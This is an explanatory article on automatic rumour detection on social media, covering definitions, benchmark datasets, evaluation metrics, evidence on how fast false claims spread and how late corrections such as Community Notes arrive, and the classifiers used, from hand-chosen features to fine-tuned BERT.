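# Automatic rumour detection on social media: how the classifiers work, why early detection matters, and how they fare on new events

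## What is a rumour, and what does a classifier have to decide?

Automatic rumour detection is a branch of natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language. It uses classifiers, which are programs that assign each item to one of a fixed set of classes. These classifiers sort social-media posts by whether they carry an unconfirmed or false claim, using the posts themselves and the replies and shares that follow. Substantial research began around 2011, mostly on Twitter (now X) and Sina Weibo, the most popular microblogging service in China.

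### Rumour, misinformation and disinformation

Most researchers use the word "rumour" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it often means something untrue. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, defines a rumour as a circulating claim that is still unverified when someone posts it. A claim is unverified if it lacks supporting evidence, or if no authoritative source or credible witness has confirmed it. It may later prove true, or partly or wholly false, or it may never be settled.

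A circulating claim can be a rumour whether it later proves true or false, as two cases from November 2014 show. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) collected tweets about both in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*. One claim was that the Bern Museum of Fine Arts would take the Gurlitt collection, a hoard of modernist art kept by a Nazi-era dealer's son. The museum did take it. The other was that the singer Prince would give an unannounced concert in Toronto that evening. Some people queued at the venue, but there was no show.

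Misinformation is false information, whatever the person sharing it believes, and disinformation is false information spread to deceive. Fans who shared the Toronto story in good faith were spreading misinformation, but anyone who made it up to fool them would have been spreading disinformation. The Gurlitt story was neither. Intent is hard to infer from a post, and none of the standard datasets label it, so classifiers in this field do not try to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate deception.

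A minority of researchers do define rumours as false. Another survey, *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2018), treats a rumour as "strictly equivalent to verified fake information". Zubiaga and his co-authors regard that usage as plainly wrong. The definition has a practical basis, since false claims are the ones a platform most wants to stop. But it makes a post's status depend on a verdict that does not yet exist when the post appears, which is awkward for early detection.

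### Four tasks

The survey by Zubiaga and colleagues divides a complete system into four tasks: rumour detection, rumour tracking, stance classification and veracity classification. A hoax from October 2014 can illustrate all four. A Twitter user posted that the footballer Michael Essien, then at AC Milan, had contracted Ebola, and Essien later denied it.

Rumour detection labels each post in a stream as a rumour or a non-rumour. The label does not indicate whether the post is true. The Essien post should be labelled a rumour, while a confirmed match report or a fan's opinion of the team should be labelled a non-rumour.

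Rumour tracking starts from a known rumour, given as a post, a sentence or a set of keywords, and searches the stream for other posts about it. Matching keywords is not enough. In one dataset on the long-running rumour that Barack Obama is a Muslim, a post saying he seems to be a Muslim counts as relevant, while a post saying he met with Muslims does not.

Stance classification labels each post about a rumour as supporting, denying, querying or commenting. In the Essien rumour, a reply asking for a source would be a query, and a joke about the club's medical staff would be a comment. The label describes the reply's position on the rumour, not on the previous speaker, so a user who agrees with somebody's denial is also denying the rumour.

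Veracity classification labels a rumour true, false or unverified, using the collected posts, often their stance labels, and sometimes outside material such as news reports. Some systems also give a confidence score between 0 and 1. The right label can change over time. Before Essien spoke, for example, the evidence would have supported only "unverified".

Not every system needs all four. The Obama rumour is already well known, so a program can skip detection and go straight to tracking. Breaking news is harder because the names and keywords of a new rumour aren't known in advance. Most researchers have worked on veracity and assumed that a person has already found the rumours. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) knew of no earlier work that covered all four tasks. In *All-in-one*, they trained a single model on detection, stance and veracity together, with veracity as the main task.

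### One name for several targets

Papers with "rumour detection" in their titles address several different problems. Under the survey's definition, the classifier separates rumours from non-rumours without judging whether they are true. *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2017) instead uses four classes: non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour and unverified rumour. This combines detection and veracity in one decision. Its abstract describes rumours as "fake information", but its introduction adopts the other definition, the only one under which a rumour can be true. Cao and colleagues define the task as a function that returns 1 if a story is confirmed as false and 0 otherwise, which puts true and unverified stories in the same class.

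Weibo datasets usually draw a different contrast, in which the rumours are posts that the platform itself has debunked. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes the other half of the standard Weibo dataset as posts from mainstream news sources, though its own table of statistics lists the same posts as "true rumors". Cao and colleagues describe them as posts from general threads. So does *CED* (2018), which collected more Weibo data by the same method and took threads that the platform's debunking centre had not listed as rumours. Whichever description is right, the classifier is separating known falsehoods from ordinary or professional posts and never has to deal with a claim that is still unresolved.

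These differences are easy to miss when one reads only the scores. Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*, point to a study that compared performance across datasets even though one was labelled for rumour or non-rumour and the others for true or false. A rumour is worth checking but not necessarily false, so a classifier trained to detect rumours can't be expected to detect false claims.

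### The standard datasets and their labels

Four collections recur throughout the literature. PHEME, named after the European research project behind it, covers nine events from 2014 and 2015. Five were breaking news: the unrest in Ferguson after a police officer shot Michael Brown, the shootings in Ottawa and at Charlie Hebdo in Paris, the Sydney café siege and the Germanwings plane crash. The other four were specific stories about Prince, Gurlitt, Essien and Vladimir Putin's ten-day absence from public view.

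Zubiaga and colleagues built PHEME with journalists, who alerted them to each event as it broke. The researchers collected tweets containing the event's main hashtags and keywords, then kept those that had been retweeted often. The threshold ranged from two retweets for small stories to up to 100 for large events. Each tweet they kept is a source post, which introduces a claim. A source post and all its replies, arranged by who answers whom, form a thread. The journalists marked every source post as rumour or non-rumour, grouped the rumours into stories, and judged whether each story had proved true, proved false or remained unverified. They did this after a consensus on the facts had emerged, when they could see the whole timeline.

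The version that Kochkina and colleagues released in 2018 has 6,425 threads. Of these, 2,402 are rumours: 1,067 true, 638 false and 697 unverified. The events range in size from 2,079 threads on Charlie Hebdo to 14 on Essien, so the researchers ran their experiments both on all nine events and on the five largest alone.

Ma and colleagues built Twitter15 and Twitter16 from two older collections that labelled each event simply as a rumour or a non-rumour. They selected the popular source posts and gathered the replies and retweets under each. The tree of reshares that grows from one source post is called a cascade; the trees in these datasets also include replies. Ma and colleagues then looked up each event on debunking websites such as Snopes and replaced its two-way label with one of the four classes. Twitter15 has 1,490 source posts, with 370 to 374 in each class, and Twitter16 has 818,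 with 203 to 205 in each class. The datasets are about a decade old but still in use, for example in *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025), which also uses PHEME.

*Detecting rumors from microblogs with recurrent neural networks* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2016) introduced Weibo16, a dataset of 2,313 rumours and 2,351 non-rumours, 4,664 items in all. *A Gradient Tree Boosting based Approach to Rumor Detecting on Sina Weibo* (2018) reports that these items have about 3.8 million comments, an average of 816 each. The rumour labels come from Sina's community management centre, which rules on posts that users report. According to Global Voices' *Targeting "Rumors" on China's Sina Weibo* (2013), the centre received about 2 million reports of rumours in a year; when it upheld one, it deleted the post and notified everyone who had received or passed it on. A "rumour"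 in Weibo16 is therefore a post that the platform ruled against, whereas in PHEME it is a post that a journalist considered unverified at the time.

### Labels for posts and labels for events

A label can apply to a single post or to a whole event. An event-level classifier takes a set of posts on one topic and gives them a single label, which suits a story that is already widespread. A post-level classifier labels each source post separately. The distinction is less clear in the datasets, because their makers often labelled an event once and then applied that label to its posts.

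The journalists who annotated PHEME decided whether each post was a rumour, but judged truth only at the level of the story. In the original annotation, they grouped 2,695 rumour threads into 250 stories. Three differently worded posts about whether Putin faced a palace coup, for example, share one verdict. The number of threads therefore overstates how many separate questions of fact the dataset contains.

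In Twitter15 and Twitter16, posts also inherit the label of their event, except when the source post denies the rumour. Ma and colleagues then flip the label, so a post denying a false rumour is marked true and a post denying a true rumour is marked false. The label therefore describes the post's own assertion, whereas in PHEME it describes the underlying claim. For example, a post announcing that Prince was not going to play in Toronto would be labelled true under the Twitter15 rule. In PHEME it would belong to a false story, and its denial would be treated as stance, which Zubiaga and colleagues had crowd workers annotate separately on a sample of 330 threads.

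### Training data, test data and three kinds of split

A classifier learns from training data, a set of posts with correct labels. Researchers then run it on test data, which they kept back from training, and compare its predictions with the correct labels. They often reserve a third portion, the development set, for adjusting the classifier's settings. What the test measures depends on how they divide the dataset.

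A random split assigns posts to the training and test sets by chance, so posts about the same event can end up in both. In PHEME, 222 of the 229 rumour threads about the Prince concert are false, so a classifier trained on many of them can do well on the rest just by associating the singer's name with "false".

An event-separated split rules this out, since no event in the test data occurs in the training data. With PHEME, researchers usually use leave-one-event-out testing, in which they train on eight events, test on the ninth, and repeat until they have tested on every event. Kochkina and colleagues chose this method because they considered it harder but closer to real use, where the next rumour will concern something new. Mu and colleagues could not apply it to Twitter15, Twitter16 or Weibo16, because those datasets do not group posts by event.

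They instead split the posts chronologically, using the oldest 70% for training, the next 10% for development and the newest 20% for testing. They also reversed the order, training on the newest posts and testing on the oldest. A chronological split imitates deployment, where a classifier can learn only from the past, but the test posts may still cover familiar topics because old rumours come back.

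### From counts to scores

Suppose a test set has 100 posts, 40 of them rumours, which is close to the proportion in PHEME. A classifier labels 50 posts as rumours, and 32 of those are rumours.

| Classifier's answer | Actual rumours | Actual non-rumours | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rumour | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Non-rumour | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, which is (32 + 42) / 100, or 74%. Precision for the rumour class is the share of flagged posts that are rumours, 32 / 50 or 64%. Recall is the share of actual rumours that the classifier finds, 32 / 40 or 80%. Raising recall usually lowers precision, because a classifier that flags more posts finds more rumours but also wrongly flags more posts that aren't rumours. Precision also drops when rumours are rarer, as they are in a live stream.

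The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an average that stays close to the lower figure. For the rumour class it is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44, or 0.71. For non-rumours, precision is 42 / 50 and recall is 42 / 60, so the same formula gives 0.76. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores, about 0.74 here, so each class counts equally however few posts it has.

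Macro-F1 and accuracy are nearly equal in this example, but they can differ widely when one class dominates. RumourEval, a 2017 competition dataset that shares threads with PHEME, has 5,568 tweets with stance labels, of which 3,685 are comments. A program that labelled every tweet a comment would be 66% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.20 because its F1 would be zero for support, denial and query.

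### Chance and the human reader

A classifier's score also has to be compared with a baseline. With four classes of equal size, random guessing is right 25% of the time. Mu and colleagues generated random answers and got 24.0% on Twitter15 and 24.8% on Twitter16, which have four classes, and 49.3% on Weibo16, which has two. An accuracy of 60% is therefore respectable on Twitter15 but poor on Weibo16. PHEME's veracity labels are uneven, so a better baseline there is to always give the most common answer, "true", which is correct for 44% of the rumours.

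Kochkina and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that a non-professional annotator is right about 60 to 65% of rumours, and note that neural models with reported accuracies of 85 to 90.5% exceed it. The estimate has a slender basis, since it comes from one person. For the 2018 paper *All-in-one*, one of its three authors labelled each rumour story from PHEME's five largest events as true, false or unverified. These labels matched the verdicts of journalists, who had followed the events and knew how they ended, in 60 to 65% of cases.

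The annotator's result is decent evidence that veracity is hard for a layperson to judge, but a much weaker benchmark for machines. The 2022 study compares it with a model's 88% accuracy on Twitter15, a different dataset with a fourth class, non-rumour, that the annotator never had to consider. Work on Twitter15 has also not separated events between training and test data, so a model could learn from labelled posts about the same claims it was later tested on.

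## Why does it matter how early a false rumour is caught?

The argument for catching false rumours early is that a false claim gains much of its audience within hours and corrections usually arrive later than that, so the sooner somebody acts, the fewer people see the claim. Researchers have measured the early spread and the delay in corrections fairly directly on Twitter and X. They rely mostly on estimates and simulations to work out how much acting sooner reduces the audience, and the answer depends a good deal on what kind of action they assume.

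### How fast false claims travel

The best-known evidence comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They took the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and searched Twitter for replies that linked to those organisations' websites. They traced each reply back to the original tweet and collected all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which some 3 million people tweeted claims more than 4.5 million times. The fact-checkers agreed with one another on 95 to 98% of the verdicts.

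True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. That figure counts only people who tweeted or retweeted the claim, so more would have seen it. True claims rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. Popular accounts do not explain the gap, because the users who spread falsehoods tended to have fewer followers. Vosoughi and colleagues found that a falsehood was still 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true claim after they allowed for followers, account age and activity. The cascades also differed in shape, which matters for classifiers that use patterns of sharing.

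The main sample contains only claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate. It includes true claims only if somebody doubted them enough to check, so it omits routine accurate news, which may spread quite differently. To test for bias, the team assembled a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. Three undergraduates judged them independently and agreed on 90%, and the false claims again spread faster and farther. This is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices did not create the result. But the team used its own rumour-detection program to find the second sample, so this comparison was also limited to rumours and did not cover news in general.

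In the PHEME threads, Zubiaga and colleagues found that early tweets supporting a still-unverified rumour drew more retweets if the rumour later proved true than if it proved false. The sample had only 330 threads, and retweet totals do not measure speed, so this hardly overturns the larger study. But it does show that false rumours do not have the advantage in every collection.

The case for early detection depends on false claims spreading quickly, even if they spread no faster than true ones. In the PHEME dataset, tweets posted while a rumour was unresolved drew a burst of retweets in their first minutes, and the burst faded in less than 20 minutes.

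### What a delay costs

For example, if the rate at which people view a post halves every 80 minutes, the share of views still to come after t minutes is 2^(−t/80). That share is 77% after 30 minutes, 35% after two hours, and less than 0.1% after 14 hours.

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, found that the median tweet collected half of its first-day views within 79.5 minutes. The mean was 131.6 minutes, because a minority of tweets took much longer. They used the view counts that Twitter began publishing in December 2022, checking about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over eleven hours and once more after a day.

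Steady halving only roughly describes the observed pattern of views. It implies that 16% of a tweet's views arrive in the first 20 minutes, but the median view count grew by a factor of 3.75 between 20 minutes and 24 hours, so about 27% had arrived by 20 minutes. Views come in faster at the start than halving implies, and later ones keep arriving for longer. Pfeffer and colleagues instead fitted many tweets with a logarithmic curve. One such curve, set to reach half of the views at 80 minutes and all of them at 24 hours, gives the share seen after t minutes as ln(1 + t/5) / ln(289). At 20 minutes this is 28%, close to the observed 27%.

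Most tweets also get few views. In a larger sample that the same researchers followed for about half an hour, the median tweet had seven. Misleading posts that attract a public correction get much more attention and keep spreading for longer. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, found that such posts took 6.25 hours on average to collect half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. Part of the difference may be selection, since a post that keeps spreading has more time to attract a correction. The table applies the three assumptions to four delays, including 18.1 hours, the median wait for a correction on X that Chuai and colleagues measured.

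| Delay | Views to come, halving every 80 minutes | Views to come, logarithmic curve | Reposts to come, halving every 6.25 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 66% | 95% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 43% | 80% |
| 14 hours | under 0.1% | 9% | 21% |
| 18.1 hours | under 0.1% | 5% | 13% |

A correction after 14 hours is practically worthless only under the first assumption. Under all three, a correction after two hours is far more valuable than one the next day.

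Each reshare shows the post to new people, and views from that reshare then decline in turn, so a claim keeps reaching people after the original post has lost its audience. Resharing also makes it more valuable to prevent early views. If every 100 views lead through reshares to 60 more, those 60 to another 36, and so on, the first 100 account for 250 views altogether, and preventing them also prevents the other 150. People also post the same claim independently, which starts separate cascades that a warning on one post doesn't affect.

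### How late corrections come

For the PHEME rumours, Zubiaga and colleagues measured the time from the first tweet to the one that, in the journalists' judgement, settled whether the rumour was true. The median was about two hours for true rumours and over 14 hours for false ones. One likely reason is that a single official statement can confirm that something happened, but ruling it out may take much longer. The journalists could identify a settling tweet for only 129 of the 227 rumours that proved true or false. Some of the others may have been settled after data collection stopped, in which case the typical delay was longer than these medians suggest. Denials also drew fewer retweets than any other kind of tweet.

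Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Hoaxy*, reached a similar figure using a different method. Over about three months, they collected 1.29 million tweets linking to 71 sites known for false stories and 155,000 linking to six fact-checking sites. They shifted one series of tweet counts against the other, hour by hour, and found that the two rose and fell together most closely at a lag of about 13 hours. This is weak evidence about any single story, because the method compares total volumes and does not match each falsehood with its correction. The researchers called the analysis preliminary, and their summary gives a range of 10 to 20 hours.

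Professional fact-checkers can be slower still. According to *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024), the first fact-check of an election narrative came out a median of three days after activity about it on X had peaked, and so even longer after the first post. Corrections can be fast when the facts are easy to check. Shao and colleagues mention that during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, it took less than an hour to correct a false report that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded.

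### Community Notes and its delay

X has its own correction system, Community Notes, which it launched as Birdwatch and expanded in October 2022. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note explaining why, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate whether the note is helpful. X shows the note to the public only if an algorithm finds enough agreement among raters who have usually disagreed in the past. Until then, the note has the status "Needs More Ratings" and only contributors can see it. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have adopted or tried out the same model, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026).

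The rule guards against one political side voting its own notes through, but meeting it takes time. In data from October 2022 to June 2024, Chuai and colleagues found a median of 18.1 hours, and a mean of 62.9, between a post and the public display of its note. *The trust consensus paradox*, from the think tank ISD, reports a median of more than 15 hours. *Asking Grok* (2026), which covers posts that users had asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, about, reports a median of 21 hours to the first helpful note. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but none suggests that notes now appear within the first few hours.

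*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that, for health-related posts, the median time before anyone wrote a note was 10.4 hours, and rating took another 7.2 hours, so more than half of the wait passed before there was anything to rate. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a similar median of 6.2 hours between the writing of a note and its promotion to "helpful", and that notes written late succeeded less often. An automatic detector could shorten the time before a note is written by pointing volunteers to suspicious posts. It could do little to speed up the rating, and AI-written notes take about as long to receive a verdict as human ones, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours in R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

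Most notes are never displayed, and in the health sample 87.9% never got enough votes to leave "Needs More Ratings". *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an estimate that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display one, and that notes have historically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 29,294 posts that at least one user had asked Grok about. Volunteers wrote a note on 15.6% of them, and X displayed one on 3.3%. Of the 968 posts with a displayed note, only 55 had it before the first user asked Grok, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that first question. The 3.3% is not a failure rate, because not every post that somebody questions is false. But readers' doubts usually come hours before the public note, and a classifier could use them as a signal.

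### What earlier action prevents

Chuai and colleagues also give the most detailed estimate of how much a note reduces reposting. They matched posts that received a public note with similar posts whose notes had stayed hidden, and compared how far reposting fell in each group after the time of display. The public notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average. The effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth, and it was larger when the note appeared soon after the post.

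The benefit was much smaller over the whole life of a post. The researchers estimated how many reposts each post would have received without its note, and found an average reduction of 14.9%, because so much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. They then simulated showing every note two hours after posting, and found that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%. The simulated effect was no longer statistically significant for notes that appeared more than 24 hours after posting.

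X's algorithm decided which notes to show, so these results do not come from a randomised experiment. But the matched posts followed similar trends before the notes were displayed, and a placebo test found no effect, as expected. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites another analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Notes can have a strong effect on the posts that receive them and only a faint one across the platform if most notes come late and most misleading posts never get one.

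A note can also lead the author to delete the post. A University of Rochester report describes a study that drew on 264,600 posts from 2024 and 2025 and compared those whose notes fell just above the threshold for public display with those whose notes fell just below it. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if the public could see the note. Posts on either side of the threshold should be nearly alike, so this design is closer to an experiment than matching is.

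*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) models action against a whole story instead of a single post. It fits the model to 454 bursts of activity around misleading stories from the 2020 US election, totalling about 10.5 million tweets. The expected number of posts in each five-minute step is exp(α + βv), where v is the story's visibility in the previous step, α sets the background level of discussion and β sets how strongly visibility generates posts. Each new post raises v according to how many followers its author has, and v fades as the audience becomes saturated and other topics compete for attention.

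The team then reran each burst with an intervention. If the platform removed everything about the story 30 minutes after the start, the total number of posts fell by 93.8%, compared with 55.6% if it waited four hours. They also simulated a "virality circuit breaker", which slows a story without deleting it, for example by switching off algorithmic recommendation. Lowering visibility by 10% from the fourth hour onwards reduced posts by 45.3%.

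The 10% cut has such a large effect because the expected number of posts grows exponentially with βv. If βv is 5, for example, cutting v by 10% multiplies the expected number of posts by e^(−0.5), a drop of 39% in a single step, and fewer posts mean less visibility in the steps that follow. The 10% refers to a quantity inside the model, not to hiding one post in ten, and nobody knows which change to a recommendation system would produce it.

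The removal figures also show that resharing gives a responder more time than the half-life of one tweet suggests. A single tweet whose views halve every 80 minutes would have only 12.5% of them left after four hours. In the model, more than half of all posts about a story came after that point, because a burst consists of many posts and reshares, each with its own decline.

There are several reasons not to take the percentages literally. The model measures time from when the burst takes off, which may be well after the first person posts the claim. The simulation removes every post that matches the search terms, presumably including those that deny the story. It also assumes that the platform catches every story. If the platform caught one in five, and the stories were of similar size, removal at 30 minutes would reduce the total by about 19% instead of 93.8%. The model reproduces the overall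 volume of the tweets the team used to build it, but no platform has tested its predictions in an experiment.

Another simulation suggests a much later deadline. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) models the removal of illegal content and finds that keeping the average delay below nine hours eliminates 95 to 100% of it. With an average delay of a day, the number of people reached falls by only about 60%. But in the election model, nearly half of the posts have appeared within four hours. Both simulations support acting sooner, but the deadline probably varies with the platform and the kind of story.

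### Southport, July 2024

Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, use a British case to explain why early detection matters. In July 2024, less than two hours after a knife attack in Southport, in north-west England, social media posts were falsely identifying the attacker as a Muslim immigrant. Despite the government's efforts to control the situation, riots followed that Zeng and colleagues count among the most violent in UK history.

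A typical correction would have come far too late for the first wave of such a story. At the median speed for false rumours in PHEME, the story would have stayed unresolved for 14 hours after the first false post, and at the median speed for Community Notes, a note would have appeared after about 18 hours.

It is less clear what a classifier could have contributed. Within two hours of an attack, few people outside the police know who the suspect is, so a system that read only the posts and replies could reasonably have labelled the claim unverified but would have had little ground for calling it false. Its use would have been to alert officials and journalists to the question about the attacker that they needed to answer first. The case does not show that a faster answer would have prevented the riots, since people may have had other reasons for joining in, and some would have disbelieved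 an official denial.

### Objections

Detection prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, and the low display rate of Community Notes shows how often nobody manages to. But detection can make the response start earlier. For health posts, the median wait is 10.4 hours for a note and another 7.2 hours for its rating, so the note appears after about 17.6 hours. If reposts halve every 6.25 hours, 14% of them are still to come at that point. If a detector alerted a volunteer who wrote the note at once, the wait would be 7.2 hours and 45% would still be to come. This is a best case, and medians do not strictly add, but the estimate suggests that a detector could be valuable even if the rest of the process stayed as slow as it is now.

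Some claims don't need a new verdict because somebody has already checked them. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a smaller network, for 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X, and found 140 of them in 916 posts. The note on X already existed when 438 of those posts appeared, so a program that recognised the claim could have attached the correction immediately. Of the matches their prototype proposed in a live-stream test, 72.6% were correct, and it found 70.1% of the known matches. This method, called rumour tracking, works only for claims that recur, so a verdict on a new rumour about a breaking event still has to wait for evidence.

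Experiments suggest that labelling a misleading post can change what people believe, particularly when the label comes with an explanation. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 36 posts to each of 1,810 Americans. Some participants saw misleading posts with a warning flag, others with a note that explained the problem. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more than the flags, and the notes helped them identify misleading posts. *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with claims about homelessness, found crowdsourced fact-checks as effective as expert ones in reducing confidence in false claims.

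Early warnings are hard to explain because an explanation requires evidence, which people lack in the first hour. A classifier's score is closer to the bare flag that participants trusted less. But a warning can reduce exposure without changing anyone's mind. If a person hesitates to repost a claim, fewer others will see it, even if that person still half believes it. The benefit seems to be limited to the post in question. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 36,077 matched pairs of posts and found no sign that corrected users behaved differently afterwards.

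The most serious objection to early warnings is that they may flag claims that prove true. Of the 330 PHEME rumours that Zubiaga and colleagues analysed, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 were never settled, so a system that warned about every rumour would have flagged more than twice as many true claims as false ones. Human verdicts do not remove the problem, because even those that raters have agreed on are often provisional. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on health and politics were more likely than others to do so. A note can lose its status without being wrong, however.

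The usual reply is that platforms should match the action to the evidence. An "unverified" label is accurate for any rumour that hasn't yet been confirmed or debunked, and the platform can remove it once confirmation arrives. For the median true rumour in PHEME, that would have been after about two hours. Limiting a story's spread is also easier to reverse than deleting it. Both measures have drawbacks, though. A true report of a gunman at large is most useful in those first two hours, and a platform that limits its spread may keep the warning from people who need it.

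## What can a classifier learn from the words of a post and its replies?

When a source post first appears, a classifier has only a sentence or two, perhaps a link, and the author's profile. The wording can hint that a post carries a rumour, but it doesn't reliably show whether the rumour is true. Replies can reveal more because some repliers know the facts or have reason to doubt the claim, but replies take time to arrive.

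### Hand-chosen features

The classifiers of the early 2010s used features, measurable properties that a researcher chooses in advance. A program turns each post, or each group of posts on one topic, into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses only that list. The table gives typical features and the patterns that Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011) found in *Information Credibility on Twitter* when they compared topics that people believed with those they doubted.

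| Type | Typical features | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Length, question and exclamation marks, emoticons, positive and negative words | Question marks and smiling emoticons were more common in doubted topics, negative words in believed ones |
| Author | Age of the account, number of earlier posts, followers | Authors of believed topics had usually posted more in the past |
| Links | Number of links, popularity of the linked sites | Topics without links were more often doubted |

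Over two months in 2010, Castillo and colleagues collected more than 2,500 topics using a tool that detects sudden bursts of keywords on Twitter. Each topic consisted of the tweets that matched a burst's keywords within two days. A first classifier separated news from chat and kept 747 topics. Seven crowd workers then read a sample of ten tweets from each topic and judged how credible the story was, and five had to agree on a label. The workers rated 306 topics almost certainly true and 302 likely or almost certainly false. They were undecided on the other 139, which the researchers left out.

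The best classifier was a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the features, with each result determining the next test. The first test used the share of a topic's tweets that contained a link. The tree matched the crowd's label for 86% of topics, whereas always giving the same answer would have matched about 50%. A tree using only the text features, including links, matched 74%, and one using only the author features matched 73%.

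The 86% measures agreement with the crowd workers, who judged from ten tweets and did not have to establish what had happened. They could label a well-written hoax credible or a clumsy eyewitness report doubtful. The labels were also more clear-cut than the workers' opinions, because the researchers removed the option "likely to be true" after workers chose it for almost every topic in a trial round.

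### How a linear classifier weighs the features

A linear classifier is simpler than a tree. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose b is −0.5, a question mark adds 1.2, a link subtracts 1.0, and every thousand earlier posts by the author subtract 0.1. These weights are invented, but their signs follow the patterns in the table. A post with a question mark and no link, by someone with 2,000 earlier posts, scores −0.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.5. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is a common way to turn the score z into a probability, and here it gives 62%. If the same post had a link, the score would be −0.5 and the probability 38%. Training finds the weights that best fit the labelled examples.

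*Rumor has it* (Qazvinian, Rosengren and colleagues, 2011) used a linear model to track rumours that were already known. The researchers collected 10,417 tweets by searching for keywords from five stories, including claims that Barack Obama was a Muslim and that Sarah Palin was getting divorced. Two annotators marked whether each tweet was about the rumour, and found that 35% were not. They also marked whether each tweet's author believed the rumour. On a sample that both annotated, they agreed almost perfectly about relevance and nearly as well about belief.

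The model had nine features. Four came from the words and parts of speech, taken singly or in pairs, two from the text of linked web pages, one from hashtags, and two from the users who had posted or retweeted the message. Each feature compared the tweet's probability under a model built from rumour tweets with its probability under a model built from the other tweets. For example, if "divorce" makes up 2% of the words in rumour tweets and 0.5% of those in other tweets, each appearance adds ln(0.02 / 0.005), or about 1.39, to the single-word feature. A word equally common in both groups adds nothing. Training then gave each feature a weight, with a penalty on large weights that can push the weight of an unhelpful feature to zero.

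Qazvinian and colleagues used the model to rank all the tweets by how likely they were to be about a given rumour. They scored the ranking by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each relevant tweet in the list. Average precision over the five rumours had a mean of 0.965, compared with 0.587 for the keyword search. The model also distinguished believers from everyone else with 93.5% accuracy, and using the words alone gave 93.4%.

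Such scores depend on having examples of the same rumour. In another test, the researchers trained the model on the other four rumours and then gradually added labelled tweets about Obama. Accuracy and average precision reached 80% after they had added about 2,000. Collecting that many labelled tweets is feasible for a rumour that has circulated for years, but not for one that is an hour old.

### Fine-tuning a language model

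A pretrained language model replaces the hand-made list of features with numbers that it computes from the text. The usual example is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. In pretraining, it learns a good deal about how words are used by predicting hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then trains it more briefly on labelled examples of a specific task, such as source posts marked as rumours or non-rumours.

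The software splits a post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front of them. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. The model then revises each vector layer by layer using information from the others, so "shot" ends up with a different vector in a post about a gunman than in one about a film. The marker has no meaning of its own, and its final vector serves as a summary of the whole post.

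A last layer turns this summary into one score per class, as a linear classifier does. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With the four classes of Twitter15, scores of 0.5 for non-rumour, 1.0 for true, 2.0 for false and 0 for unverified give probabilities of 13%, 21%, 58% and 8%. The training error is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. In this example, it is 0.55 if the rumour was false and 1.55 if it was true. Training adjusts the last layer and the layers beneath it to reduce this error, so the summary vector comes to reflect whatever separates the classes.

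Fine-tuning makes small adjustments to a model. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, used a learning rate of 0.00002 to fine-tune RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on Reddit comments. They fed in eight comments at a time and went through the training set up to ten times. To guard against memorising the examples, they held back 15% of the training set and stopped early if the score on that part failed to improve for two rounds.

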